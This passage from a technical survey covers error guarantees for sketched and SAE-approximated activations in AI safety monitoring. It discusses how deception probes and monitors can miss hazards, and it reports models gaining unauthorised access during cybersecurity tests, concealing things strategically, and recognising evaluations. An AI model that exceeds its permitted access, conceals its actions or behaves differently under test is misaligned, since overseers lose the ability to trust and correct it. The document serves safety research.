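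They prove that, for any B of at least 2, the second player can use a number of queries polynomial in m and B to find a distribution of vectors on which the answers are wrong with constant probability. This works with high probability against every matrix with up to n − O(log(nB)) rows, even if the first player has unlimited computing power. Since n rows are enough to store x exactly, a sketch that has to withstand this many adaptive queries can hardly compress x at all.

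Correct answers leak information about the sketch. A vector that overlaps more than usual with the rows of Π looks longer in the sketch than it is, so it is slightly more likely to get the answer "long". Over many queries, these small correlations reveal the row space of Π, and therefore its null space. A long vector in the null space has the same sketch as the zero vector, so no rule that answers from the sketch can be right about both.

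The theorem also applies to a service that returns accurate dot products for any pair of vectors, because the dot product of x with itself is its squared length.

Later results extended the theorem and reduced the number of queries:

- *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (2024) proves a similar result for sketches that estimate how many coordinates are non-zero. For integer data it needs about m⁸ queries. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) establishes tight bounds of about m² for this problem.
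- Hardt and Woodruff's queries use real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers store activations with a limited number of bits. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting Linear Sketches*, extended the theorem to integer vectors and integer matrices of bounded size.
- Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *The Cost of Compression*, needed only about m² queries to defeat any length sketch, if n is at least of order m². Either many answers are wrong, or the queries yield a vector that defeats the best estimator for those queries. The estimator in use might still get that vector right.
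- Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, removed this last gap for n > 40m. They force a batch in which the share of wrong answers is as close to half as desired. Guessing at random would do about as well.

Cohen and Stemmer's bound on the number of queries is of order m + ε²m² ln(2 + ε²m), where m is the length of the sketch. For m = 1,840 and ε = 0.3, this is about 1.6 million queries, ignoring constants, whereas the same sketch can handle ten billion pairs of vectors fixed in advance. The bound requires n > 40m, so at a width of n = 4,096 it applies only to sketches of up to 102 numbers. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem still covers longer sketches.

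Refitting doesn't avoid the problem either. Cohen and Stemmer allow the answering player to know Π and the whole history of the game, and to change its answering rule after every query. The sketch has lost the information, so a better rule can't recover it.

### Adaptivity without malice

Woodruff and Zhou (2026) stress in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that adaptive inputs can arise without an adversary whenever people explore data interactively and use one result to choose the next question.

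Suppose an auditor has a sketch of 1,840 numbers for each activation, along with labels for honest and deceptive text. The auditor averages the reconstructions x̂ = ΠᵀΠx within each group, takes the difference between the two averages, and rescales it to length 1 to get a readout w. Let g be the difference between the groups' average original activations. By the earlier formula for the error of x̂, ΠᵀΠg is typically about 1.80 times as long as g, so w separates the reconstructed groups by about 1.80‖g‖. No readout of length 1 can separate the original group averages by more than ‖g‖, and w separates them by only about 0.56‖g‖.

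The sketch overstates the separation by a factor of 3.2. Its error of 1.24‖g‖ is four times what the finite-list bound allows for a readout fixed in advance. The auditor's readout contains noise from Π, so evaluating it with the same Π counts that noise as signal.

The auditor can avoid this error by fitting weights z directly to the sketch, because

z·Πx = (Πᵀz)·x.

A readout of the sketch with weights z exactly equals a readout of the original activation with weights Πᵀz, however the auditor chose z. The mistake in the example was to treat the sketched value of w as a measurement of w·x.

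Training that responds to a readout's output is also adaptive, because each update changes later activations in a way that depends on earlier readings.

### Fresh sketches, secrecy and limits on queries

The simplest defence is to draw a new sketch for every query. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) calls this trivial, since the total size of the sketches grows in proportion to the number of queries. This defence also requires the original activations because, as Hardt and Woodruff point out, nobody can apply a new matrix to a vector stored only as an old sketch.

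If the auditor submits queries in batches and sees no answers until a batch is complete, one fresh sketch per batch is enough. Each batch can be as large as the finite-list guarantee permits.

Adding noise to the answers, or computing each from a random part of the sketch, limits how much they reveal about the sketch. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a general method that answers t adaptive queries with about √t independent sketches. For 10,000 queries, that is about 100 sketches of 1,840 numbers each, or 184,000 numbers per activation, 45 times the width of the original. Cohen and Stemmer's result implies that, at constant accuracy, no method using a fixed linear sketch of the same total size can answer many more adaptive length queries.

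Strictly limiting what the auditor sees can greatly reduce the number of rows needed. Suppose the auditor asks 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a readout exceeds a threshold on any activation, and chooses each readout using only the previous answers. There are about a million possible sequences of answers, so the auditor's strategy can lead to at most about a million different readouts. All of them are fixed before the draw, even though nobody knows which ones the auditor will use. The finite-list guarantee therefore covers them all, on a billion activations, with 2,570 rows at ε = 0.3. Each further yes-or-no question adds about 44 rows, while a question with a 16-bit answer would add about 700. Woodruff and Zhou describe a similar union bound over possible histories for data streams.

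Cryptography can also protect a sketch when everyone knows Π, because finding a short integer vector in the null space of Π may be too hard to compute. But the guarantee that Woodruff and Zhou report for lengths is very loose. For integer coordinates of size at most M, the estimated length can be off by a factor of M√(n/m). With 8-bit activations of width n = 4,096 and a sketch of m = 1,024 numbers, that factor is about 250.

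### Checking the drawn sketch

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by declaring a subspace W and testing the sketch on it. If the columns of U are again perpendicular unit vectors spanning W, the singular values of ΠU give the exact ε, so the bound has no failure probability. It holds for every readout and activation in W, even if someone who knows Π picks them to make the sketch fail.

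The restriction to activations in W matters. If x has a component outside W, the sketch can mix it into the readout, and the singular values of ΠU do not limit this effect for a readout chosen after the draw. While the original activations are available, the developer can check them directly by computing the d numbers

Uᵀ(x̂ − x).

The length of this vector is the largest error that any unit readout in W can have on x. As before, storing Uᵀx would be exact and usually take less space. The check is more useful when the sketch already exists for another purpose. An auditor given only Π can also compute the singular values of ΠU without revealing W.

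A second sketch can check the first once the original activations are gone. *Randomized linear algebra for model reduction. Part II* (2019) proves that an independent sketch Π* can bound the error of Π on vectors chosen after studying Π, provided the choice did not depend on Π*. In the misleading readout example, a second sketch of 1,840 numbers would measure the separation as 0.56‖g‖, with a typical error of 0.03‖g‖.

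The same method can certify Π on a whole subspace W. The second sketch, Π*, needs to be accurate only for the vector in W that Π distorts most, because that vector does not depend on Π*. *Randomized Gram-Schmidt process with application to GMRES* (2020) notes that users can therefore choose the size of Π from experience and still obtain a certificate. Like a held-out test set, Π* loses its value if the auditor keeps using its results to choose new readouts, so it is best kept for a final list of readouts.

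Families other than subspaces also allow a guarantee against someone who knows the sketch. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a way for a developer to prove which data it used to train a model. After each update, the software multiplies the model's weight matrices by fixed random projections and records a hash of the results. A dishonest developer could hide a change to the weights in the null space of a projection, but Liu and Sharma prove that, with probability 1, no sparse change lies there. To leave the hashes unchanged, the developer would have to alter many weights, which makes the change easier to detect when a verifier replays randomly chosen training steps. The theorem guarantees only that a sparse change alters the projection, however slightly, which is enough for comparing hashes but does not bound the error of a readout.

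## From preserved readouts to preserved behaviour

A guarantee on readouts covers a single layer, but a network's behaviour depends on what every later layer does with the activation. Preserving readouts therefore does not ensure that behaviour is preserved. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE, for example, improved refitted readouts on average, but GPT-2 completed names less accurately with it than with ordinary SAEs. A worst-case bound carries over to later layers, but it usually gets looser at each one.

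### Passing an error through later layers

Consider a later component with 16,384 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of x and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The component's outputs are weighted sums of the results. Suppose a finite-list guarantee covers every neuron's input weights, so that replacing x with x̂ changes each neuron's sum by at most ε. Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases a difference, so each neuron's result also changes by at most ε. An output that gives the neurons weights a₁, a₂, … then changes by at most

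ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

If these weights all have the same size and their squares add up to 1, each is 1/128 in size and the bound is 128ε. If the errors had independent random signs, they would mostly cancel and the output would change by about ε or less. But the guarantee limits only the size of each error, not its sign, so the bound has to assume the worst combination of signs.

A bound that covers every unit readout is stronger, because it limits the length of x − x̂. The usual way to pass such a bound through a network uses Lipschitz constants. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

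‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The constants of successive layers multiply, so if the later layers have constants L₁, L₂, …, the output changes by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × ‖x − x̂‖.

Each layer of a transformer computes g(x) and adds it to the layer's input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the full map x + g(x) can have a constant as high as 2. Over 20 such layers, the error bound grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Guaranteeing a final error below 1% of the original activation's length would require an initial error below about one part in 100 million of that length.

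Ordinary rounding shows how loose this bound is. Developers often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change each number by up to about 0.4%. Under the bound, this rounding could produce an error 4,000 times as long as the activation after 20 layers, but models work well in this format.

An error reaches the bound only if each layer adds a change that is as long as the error and points in exactly the same direction. If each change were instead perpendicular to the error but equally long, the error would grow by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 1,000 over 20 layers. Attention makes a bound even harder to obtain because attention scores multiply pairs of activations, so they become more sensitive as the activations get longer. A finite Lipschitz constant therefore requires a limit on activation length.

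### Compact proofs

Knowing how a particular network computes its answer can give a much better bound than a general constant for each layer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer, a width of 32 and no MLP layers. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs is 99.92%.

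The transformers solve the task with an attention layer that scores larger numbers higher, so that each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The layer then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, and the largest usually dominates.

A proof here consists of a computation on the model's weights and a theorem that the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. They wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of the explanation above. The table gives averages over the 151 models for five of these strategies.

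| How the proof treats the inputs | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks cases with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Checks pairs of numbers and assumes the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Checks pairs, and bounds the attention scores without multiplying out their matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

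The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on every sequence made from the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number from the input, it is also right on the full input. The proof therefore needs on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. It loses some accuracy because it assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

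Correcting for shared terms doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but minimising each part separately gives 0 for the first (at y = 0) and −10 for the second (at y = 10), which proves only that the sum is at least −10. Moving the shared term into one part before minimising removes the error. Gross and colleagues knew which terms to move from their explanation of what each part of the model depends on.

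The last proof in the table saves few operations overall because the researchers found no short way to handle the copying step. Their explanation of that step gave them no way to check it without multiplying out the matrices.

These proofs make much more pessimistic assumptions about the unexplained parts of a model than ordinary interpretability experiments do. Researchers often test whether a component matters by setting it to zero. When Gross and colleagues did this to the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. A proof instead has to assume that whatever it leaves unexplained takes the most harmful values possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations obtained by other methods. A more faithful explanation should leave less room for harm and give a tighter bound. Gross and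 colleagues found some evidence of this. Among proofs that treat the table of attention scores as having rank 1, the bounds were generally tighter for models whose table was closer to rank 1.

Later papers applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for a large fraction of the models it examined. Many of the models for which the method failed did not fit the proposed explanation, so a proof can fail because the explanation is wrong as well as because the proof method is weak.

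*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended compact proofs to a layer of 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what this layer computes only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes a rectangle whose height matches a curve at one point. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height anywhere in the rectangle differs from the rectangle's by at most twice the distance from that point. Adding up these maximum differences bounds the error for every input without running the model on any of them.

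The proved bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency involved, while the true error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation has some validity, because a proof that ignored the neurons' structure would need more computation to achieve it. The bound is still more than ten times too large because some rectangles overestimate the integral and others underestimate it, and Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to prove how much these errors cancel.

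### Structureless noise

Gross and colleagues identify errors with no known pattern, which they call structureless noise, as the main obstacle to short proofs. Their clearest example involves the attention scores, which are the product of four matrices. After they removed the largest one or two components from each matrix, the remainders looked random. Multiplying the four remainders gives the part of the scores that the explanation leaves out.

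The table gives several bounds on how much this part can change the difference between two numbers' scores in one of the models. For comparison, increasing a number by 1 normally raises its score by about 7.

| Method | Largest possible error | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and inspect the result | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of the matrices and bound the rest | 7.9 | 1.1 |
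| Multiply all four and use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use each matrix's largest singular value | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Use each matrix's Frobenius norm | 2,732 | 390 |

The bound of 43 is a small-scale example of the Lipschitz argument, because a matrix's largest singular value is its Lipschitz constant. With only four factors, the bound is already 23 times the true error. The Frobenius norm takes less compute, but the bound it gives allows an error that could outweigh a difference of 390 between two inputs, and the inputs only go up to 63.

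Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random draws from the same distribution to find out how large the error would be if the remainders were random. The largest error averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders have some structure. They produce larger errors for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that this pattern survives training because a large maximum usually exceeds the next-largest number by a wider margin.

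The random replacement gives a good estimate of the true error and takes little compute, but it proves nothing about the original matrices. A developer could make the error much larger by deliberately aligning the remainders, without changing the distribution of their entries. Ruling this out requires a calculation with the original matrices.

That calculation is practical for a purely linear chain. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, about as many as a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process ten tokens. A developer could avoid most of the looseness by multiplying out the chain, although the proof would be longer. Real networks have neurons and attention between the matrices, so there is no single product to compute. The number of separate paths through a network also grows exponentially with its depth.

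Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors do not build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments, which assume that unexplained errors behave typically unless there is a known reason to expect otherwise. The resulting estimates would be much closer to the truth, but a monitor that relied on them could miss errors that align in an unusual way.

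### Separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues base their agenda for worst-case guarantees on renormalisation, a family of methods in physics that replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that gives the same predictions for chosen measurements. For example, physicists can describe how a magnet responds to temperature without tracking each atom.

The claim they want to prove concerns one observable X, which could be a model's score on a task or the output of a safety probe in a later layer. Let c be the part of the activation that the approximation keeps and u the part it discards. One way to write the claim is

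|X(c + u) − X(c + u′)| ≤ ε for all u and u′ in an allowed range.

Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales, and want it to cover even rare disturbances that could be catastrophic. Unlike a uniform guarantee on readouts, it allows an approximation to erase a readout completely as long as X does not depend on it, so it could hold for an approximation with far fewer dimensions than the activation. But X depends on every layer between the approximation and the measurement, so a proof has to account for how errors grow in those layers.

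They also describe a weaker version, which they consider reasonably achievable. It is a statement about probabilities, such as

P(|X(c + u) − X(c + u′)| > ε, given c) ≤ η,

where u and u′ now follow the distribution that arises in practice. If η is one in a thousand, the weaker version permits a large change in one case out of every thousand. It would therefore allow the rare failures that the stronger claim rules out, and it could stop holding altogether if the distribution changed.

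No one has proved either version for a realistic network. Greenspan and colleagues stress that the property is not automatic, since anyone can define a coarser description of a system, but only some systems have coarse behaviour that is insulated from the details. Physicists can prove it for many idealised theories, partly because most interactions are between neighbours in space. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent of distance, and researchers do not yet know which ordering of features, from coarse to fine, a network follows. Ordering by variance, as in the truncated SVD, is one candidate.

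The agenda describes one way this could go wrong, which is that a discarded quantity could be "dangerously irrelevant". Physicists use this term for a quantity that shrinks in the coarser description but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. In a network, this could be a direction with little variance that later layers amplify. If each layer doubled a component with a thousandth of the activation's length, the component would be about as long as the original activation after ten layers. Discarding it would barely change the reconstruction error but could change the model's answer.

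As the agenda recommends, researchers can test for such cases by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring X. The largest change they find is a lower bound on the worst case, so the test can refute separation of scales but not establish it. Greenspan and colleagues accept that worst-case guarantees may be unattainable in some settings.

### Maximum deviation and average loss

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a quantity that compares two models directly, without following errors through their layers. For a model f, a reference model f₀ that experts regard as safe, and a set C of inputs, the maximum deviation is

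max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where x here is the model's input and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The set C should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, however unlikely. For a medical model, Wei and colleagues would include a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

The maximum is easy to compute for some models. A decision tree gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf, so comparing two trees with 100 leaves each means checking at most 10,000 pairs of overlapping leaves, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. An additive model sums a separate function of each input feature, so the difference between two additive models can be maximised one feature at a time. With ten features that take 100 values each, this requires about 1,000 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues obtain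 upper and lower bounds on the maximum. They leave methods tailored to neural networks as an open problem.

Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate the input that produced it. It doesn't prove that the new model is unsafe, because that model may have learned something useful that the reference missed. For approximations, a natural reference would be the original network, whether or not anyone considers it safe. A small maximum deviation would then show that conclusions about the approximation's outputs also hold for the original's, up to that deviation.

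Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use an SAE to prove a bound of a very different kind. It limits a language model's average loss on new text from the same source. They replace the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and allow only a pool of P dictionary features. With high probability, the original model's average loss is then at most the sum of these terms:

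- the measured loss of the restricted model
- the measured average difference in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions
- a penalty for inputs that need features outside the pool
- a complexity term that grows with the number of possible pools
- a small allowance for sampling error in the measured difference.

For GPT-2 small, with 70,000 test sequences, the terms are 7.35, 0.22, 0.23, 6.96 and about 0.1 bits per token, which total 14.86. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would give 15.62 bits. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

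The bound is much looser than it needs to be. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the original model's measured loss would give a tighter one. At this sample size, that would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. They prefer their bound because it relates generalisation to the features in the SAE. However, the GPT-2 pool contains 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so it gives little evidence that the model uses a small set of concepts. The number of features active per token, 64, does not appear in the complexity term.

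Most of the complexity term comes from a loose way of counting the possible pools. Choosing 24,390 features to keep is the same as choosing 186 to leave out, and counting pools by what they leave out reduces the term from 6.96 bits to about 1.5, and the whole bound to about 9.4.

Even a perfectly tight version would be an average over text, so it could hide rare failures, as average reconstruction error can. The maximum deviation would show the full size of such a failure, because a single input can determine the maximum. The difference in loss between the original and the reconstructed model is also an average, so the certificate does not limit how much the SAE changes the output on any particular input.

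### Circuits certified over input regions

For small networks, software can prove worst-case bounds over continuous regions of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply such software to circuits, which keep only some of a network's components. Their input guarantee requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in small regions around chosen examples. Wei and colleagues suggest the same kind of region for images and other high-dimensional data.

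To check this, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. They then use a neural network verifier to test whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. Verifiers can give much tighter bounds than a product of Lipschitz constants because they track the range of values each neuron can take within the region. For example, if a neuron's sum is positive throughout the region, the verifier can treat that neuron as exactly linear.

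The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the network would still pass the test without it. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of this search on standard image tasks, one that tests sampled inputs and one that calls the verifier each time.

| Images | Sampled test: share of circuits that hold across the region | Components kept, sampled test | Components kept, verified test | Time per verified circuit |
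|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits hold across their regions by construction. They are only slightly larger than the others, so their main drawback is the extra computation. The sampled search takes less than a second.

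A circuit's output also depends on what replaces the components outside it. Researchers usually set them to zero or to their average values. Hadad and colleagues' patching guarantee instead covers every combination of values that these components could take on a single input in a region, while the circuit processes a fixed example. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard, compared with all of the verified circuits.

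Keeping more components does not always make a circuit more accurate. In one example from Hadad and colleagues, a toy network combines six yes-or-no signals with exclusive-or, an operation in which two equal signals cancel. The first signal alone gives the right answer, and the second and third are equal. Adding only the second to the circuit makes it wrong, and then adding the third makes it right again. An approximation can become less accurate in the same way if it keeps only one of two errors that used to cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit that meets both of their guarantees still meets them as components are added, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any combination of the components' possible values is itself possible.

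The same approach could in principle connect a readout guarantee to behaviour. If the true activation provably lies within distance r of x̂, a verifier could check whether any activation in that ball changes the network's output by more than δ. The ball would contain many activations that no text produces, so the check could fail even when the network is safe on real inputs. Scale is a bigger obstacle. Hadad and colleagues tested only small image networks, and they note that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

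## What a safety case could rest on such a guarantee

Suppose a developer logs sketched activations from a deployed model. An auditor then runs a list of deception probes on the log, and no probe reaches its alarm threshold. To conclude that the model was not deceiving its users, the auditor needs five premises:

1. The approximation is accurate to within ε for every readout in a stated family F.
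2. Some readout in F would reveal the hazard.
3. Every measured score is below the alarm threshold by more than ε.
4. The bound covers the inputs that the model receives in deployment.
5. The readout tracks the model's behaviour.

Theorems about sketches can establish accuracy, and checking the margin takes one subtraction. The other premises need experiments.

### Accuracy and the choice of readouts

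The accuracy premise is the easiest to defend, but it assumes that the readouts and activations don't depend on the random matrix Π. A faulty random number generator could break this assumption, and so could an auditor who designs a probe after studying the sketch. To guard against these problems, the auditor can commit to a list of probes before supplying the random seed, and the developer can compare exact and sketched scores on a sample while it still has the full activations.

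Showing that F contains a readout for the hazard is much harder. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) outlines a safety argument that depends on this premise (ASL-4 is a capability level in Anthropic's safety policy). A monitor would check for features "of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activated more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer would go back to a weaker model.

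The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. SAEs and similar tools generally learn only features that occur in their data, and these features should almost never occur. Developers could look for them in the model as it was before safety training, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from other sources, or in a model prompted or perturbed into misbehaving. These methods all assume that a feature found in one setting will also work in deployment. Milder concepts such as deception are easier to study. A model can lie harmlessly in a party game, and the "deception" feature found there might also activate when the model lies about a backdoor in code.

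According to a reply defending the sketch, finding these features is indeed an open problem, and a combination of features might work better than any single one. For example, a rule could raise the alarm if "harmful plan" is active and "this is fiction" is not. A uniform guarantee extends to such rules, as long as each readout in the rule is more than ε away from its own threshold.

The developer could also make F larger, since going from 10,000 readouts to a million lengthens the sketch by only about 16%. But a larger F helps only if it contains the right readout, which may not exist if the network represents the concept nonlinearly, as in the modular division experiment.

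### The margin

Scores are easiest to compare with ε when expressed as cosines, and the developer can store each activation's exact length as one extra number. Suppose the alarm threshold is a cosine of 0.15 and the highest score in the log is 0.06. If ε is 0.1, the true score could be as high as 0.16, so the argument fails. If ε is 0.08, the true score is at most 0.14, and the argument succeeds.

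For 10,000 readouts, a million activations and a 1% chance of failure, the finite-list formula requires about 12,900 rows at ε = 0.1 and 19,700 at ε = 0.08. The table shows how the required length depends on the highest score, with the threshold still at 0.15.

| Highest score in the log | The error must be below | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 6,070 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 7,890 |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 15,700 |
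| 0.10 | 0.05 | 48,900 |

Even if every score were zero, the sketch would be longer than an activation of width 4,096. At that width, the sketch saves space only if the margin is greater than about 0.187.

An auditor who mainly wants to avoid missing a hazard can use a much shorter sketch. If the auditor decides in advance to raise the alarm at any estimated score above 0.06, an activation with a true score of at least 0.15 is missed only when the sketch's error for that readout and activation is 0.09 or more. Errors on the other ten billion pairs don't matter, so the bound for a single pair applies. Under that bound, limiting the chance of a miss to 1% requires about 3,250 rows, though a normal approximation suggests about 680 would be enough.

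The disadvantage of a short sketch is that it raises more false alarms. With 680 rows, the typical error is about 0.038, so a harmless activation with a true score near zero crosses the 0.06 line about 6% of the time. With 3,250 rows, this happens about 300 times in a million. A short sketch could work as a first screen if someone can check the flagged cases exactly. It could not support the original argument, because with 10,000 probes and a million activations the highest score would almost certainly be above 0.06.

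### Deployment inputs and behaviour

If the log comes from tests, a bound on its scores applies only to those tests. If T independent inputs drawn from deployment produce no alarms, we can say with 95% confidence that the alarm rate is below about 3/T. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion such inputs with no alarms. Users who search for harmful inputs could also make alarms far more common than in the sample.

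One solution is to sketch the activations from deployment itself. The guarantee for a random sketch does not depend on the kind of text, so it holds for unfamiliar kinds of text as well as familiar ones. An approximation fitted to test data has no such guarantee. But even a perfect log of deployment can only support claims about past traffic, and a decision to release a new model needs evidence about future inputs.

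The premise that the readout tracks behaviour can fail even if every score is exact. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem that probes detect correlations, so what a probe finds may not be a variable that the network computes with. Peiris (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic studied the model's misaligned behaviour using SAE features and "emotion vectors", directions associated with emotions such as fear. The results fit two explanations. The vectors may track something like emotions that drive the model's behaviour, or they may be partial views of a richer representation of the situation. Anthropic did not report results from both tools on the most relevant episodes, so Peiris proposes applying the emotion probes to the episodes in which the model strategically concealed something.

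Experiments that change the network give better evidence than correlations. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, switch off a feature and see whether the misbehaviour stops. If it stops in many realistic models trained this way, the feature probably helps cause the misbehaviour. But an untested model could produce the same behaviour through other features. This is a serious problem for Grosse's sketch, which requires that the model cannot commit sabotage without triggering the monitor. An ordinary alarm can rely on a signal that only correlates with the hazard, but only as long as the correlation holds in deployment.

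### The exact-readout objection

The most serious objection to using a guarantee in this argument is that a developer with the full activations and a known list of readouts can compute every score exactly, so it doesn't need an approximation. The table compares the options for 10,000 readouts of one activation of width 4,096.

| What the developer stores | Numbers stored | Multiplications | Largest error in a score |
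|---|---|---|---|
| The highest exact score | 1 | 41 million | 0 |
| All the exact scores | 10,000 | 41 million | 0 |
| The activation itself | 4,096 | None | 0 |
| A sketch with ε = 0.08 | 19,700 | 81 million | 0.08 |

The sketch takes more storage and more computation than any of the exact methods, and it is less accurate. A longer list of readouts doesn't change this, because the developer can always keep the activation. Faster random matrices would reduce the computation but not the storage.

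This objection is decisive for monitoring a running model with known probes. It does not apply if nobody knows the readout yet or if the full activations no longer exist. It is also weaker if the auditor must check the developer's claims without access to the activations.

### Claims that nothing relevant was left out

Researchers use SAEs because they don't know all the relevant readouts in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but the set was incomplete. If a safety case rules out dangerous features because researchers found none with an SAE, it needs a bound on what the SAE could have missed.

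The length of the reconstruction error limits how much replacing x with x̂ can change any readout w·x, including one chosen by someone who knows the SAE. If the squared error is 0.64% of the activation's squared length, the readout changes by at most 0.08 times the product of the lengths of w and x. A squared error of 1% gives a limit of 0.1, which would be too large in the margin example. The developer can store the error's length next to each sparse code. With 50 active features, the log then takes up about 100 numbers per activation, far fewer than a sketch with a similar guarantee.

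Current SAEs often have much larger errors once the dominant directions are set aside. If one direction holds 99% of an activation's squared length, no readout perpendicular to it can have a cosine above 0.1 with the activation, so a threshold of 0.15 would never raise an alarm. The developer would have to remove that direction and measure scores and errors relative to the remainder. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen example, SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which corresponds to an error limit of roughly 0.57 and is too weak for most purposes.

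Even a tight bound would not show that researchers had correctly interpreted the features.

### Audits of logs and later readouts

Developers sometimes need to use old logs to answer new questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search, made after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident there and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

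That search used text, but researchers could search stored activations for a concept in the same way. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, storing one layer's activations at a width of 4,096 would take about 39 petabytes at 16 bits per number. Storing a screening sketch of 680 numbers for each token would take about 6.5 petabytes. Researchers could then apply a probe invented after the incident to the stored sketches, provided they developed it without using the sketch.

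An exact method is available here too. A token of text takes only a few bytes to store, so a developer that keeps the transcripts and the model can rerun the model on the text and recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences. A sketch is worth storing only if rerunning the model would take too much compute, if the developer can't keep the text or the model, or if the auditor can't run the model. The screening method could reduce the compute needed for rerunning, since only the flagged 6% or so would need an exact check.

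Outside auditors may have very limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, using only the internal version of the report. With a sketch of the activations, such reviewers could test some claims themselves, but they would still need assurance that the log was complete and came from the right model.

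### Proof that a concept was removed

A safety case could also use such a guarantee to show that some information is absent. LEACE offers an exact guarantee of this against linear predictors. This could help with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added steering vectors to the model's activations to suppress features that might lead it to believe it was in a test. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without this intervention.

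If the average activation at a layer were the same in tests and in real use, an ordinary linear probe fitted at that layer could not tell the two apart. Steering along a few known directions doesn't guarantee that the averages match. Even if they did, later layers could still detect a test, just as they recovered the image background after linear erasure. An auditor would therefore also have to check those layers and the model's behaviour.

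### Interpretability in published risk reports

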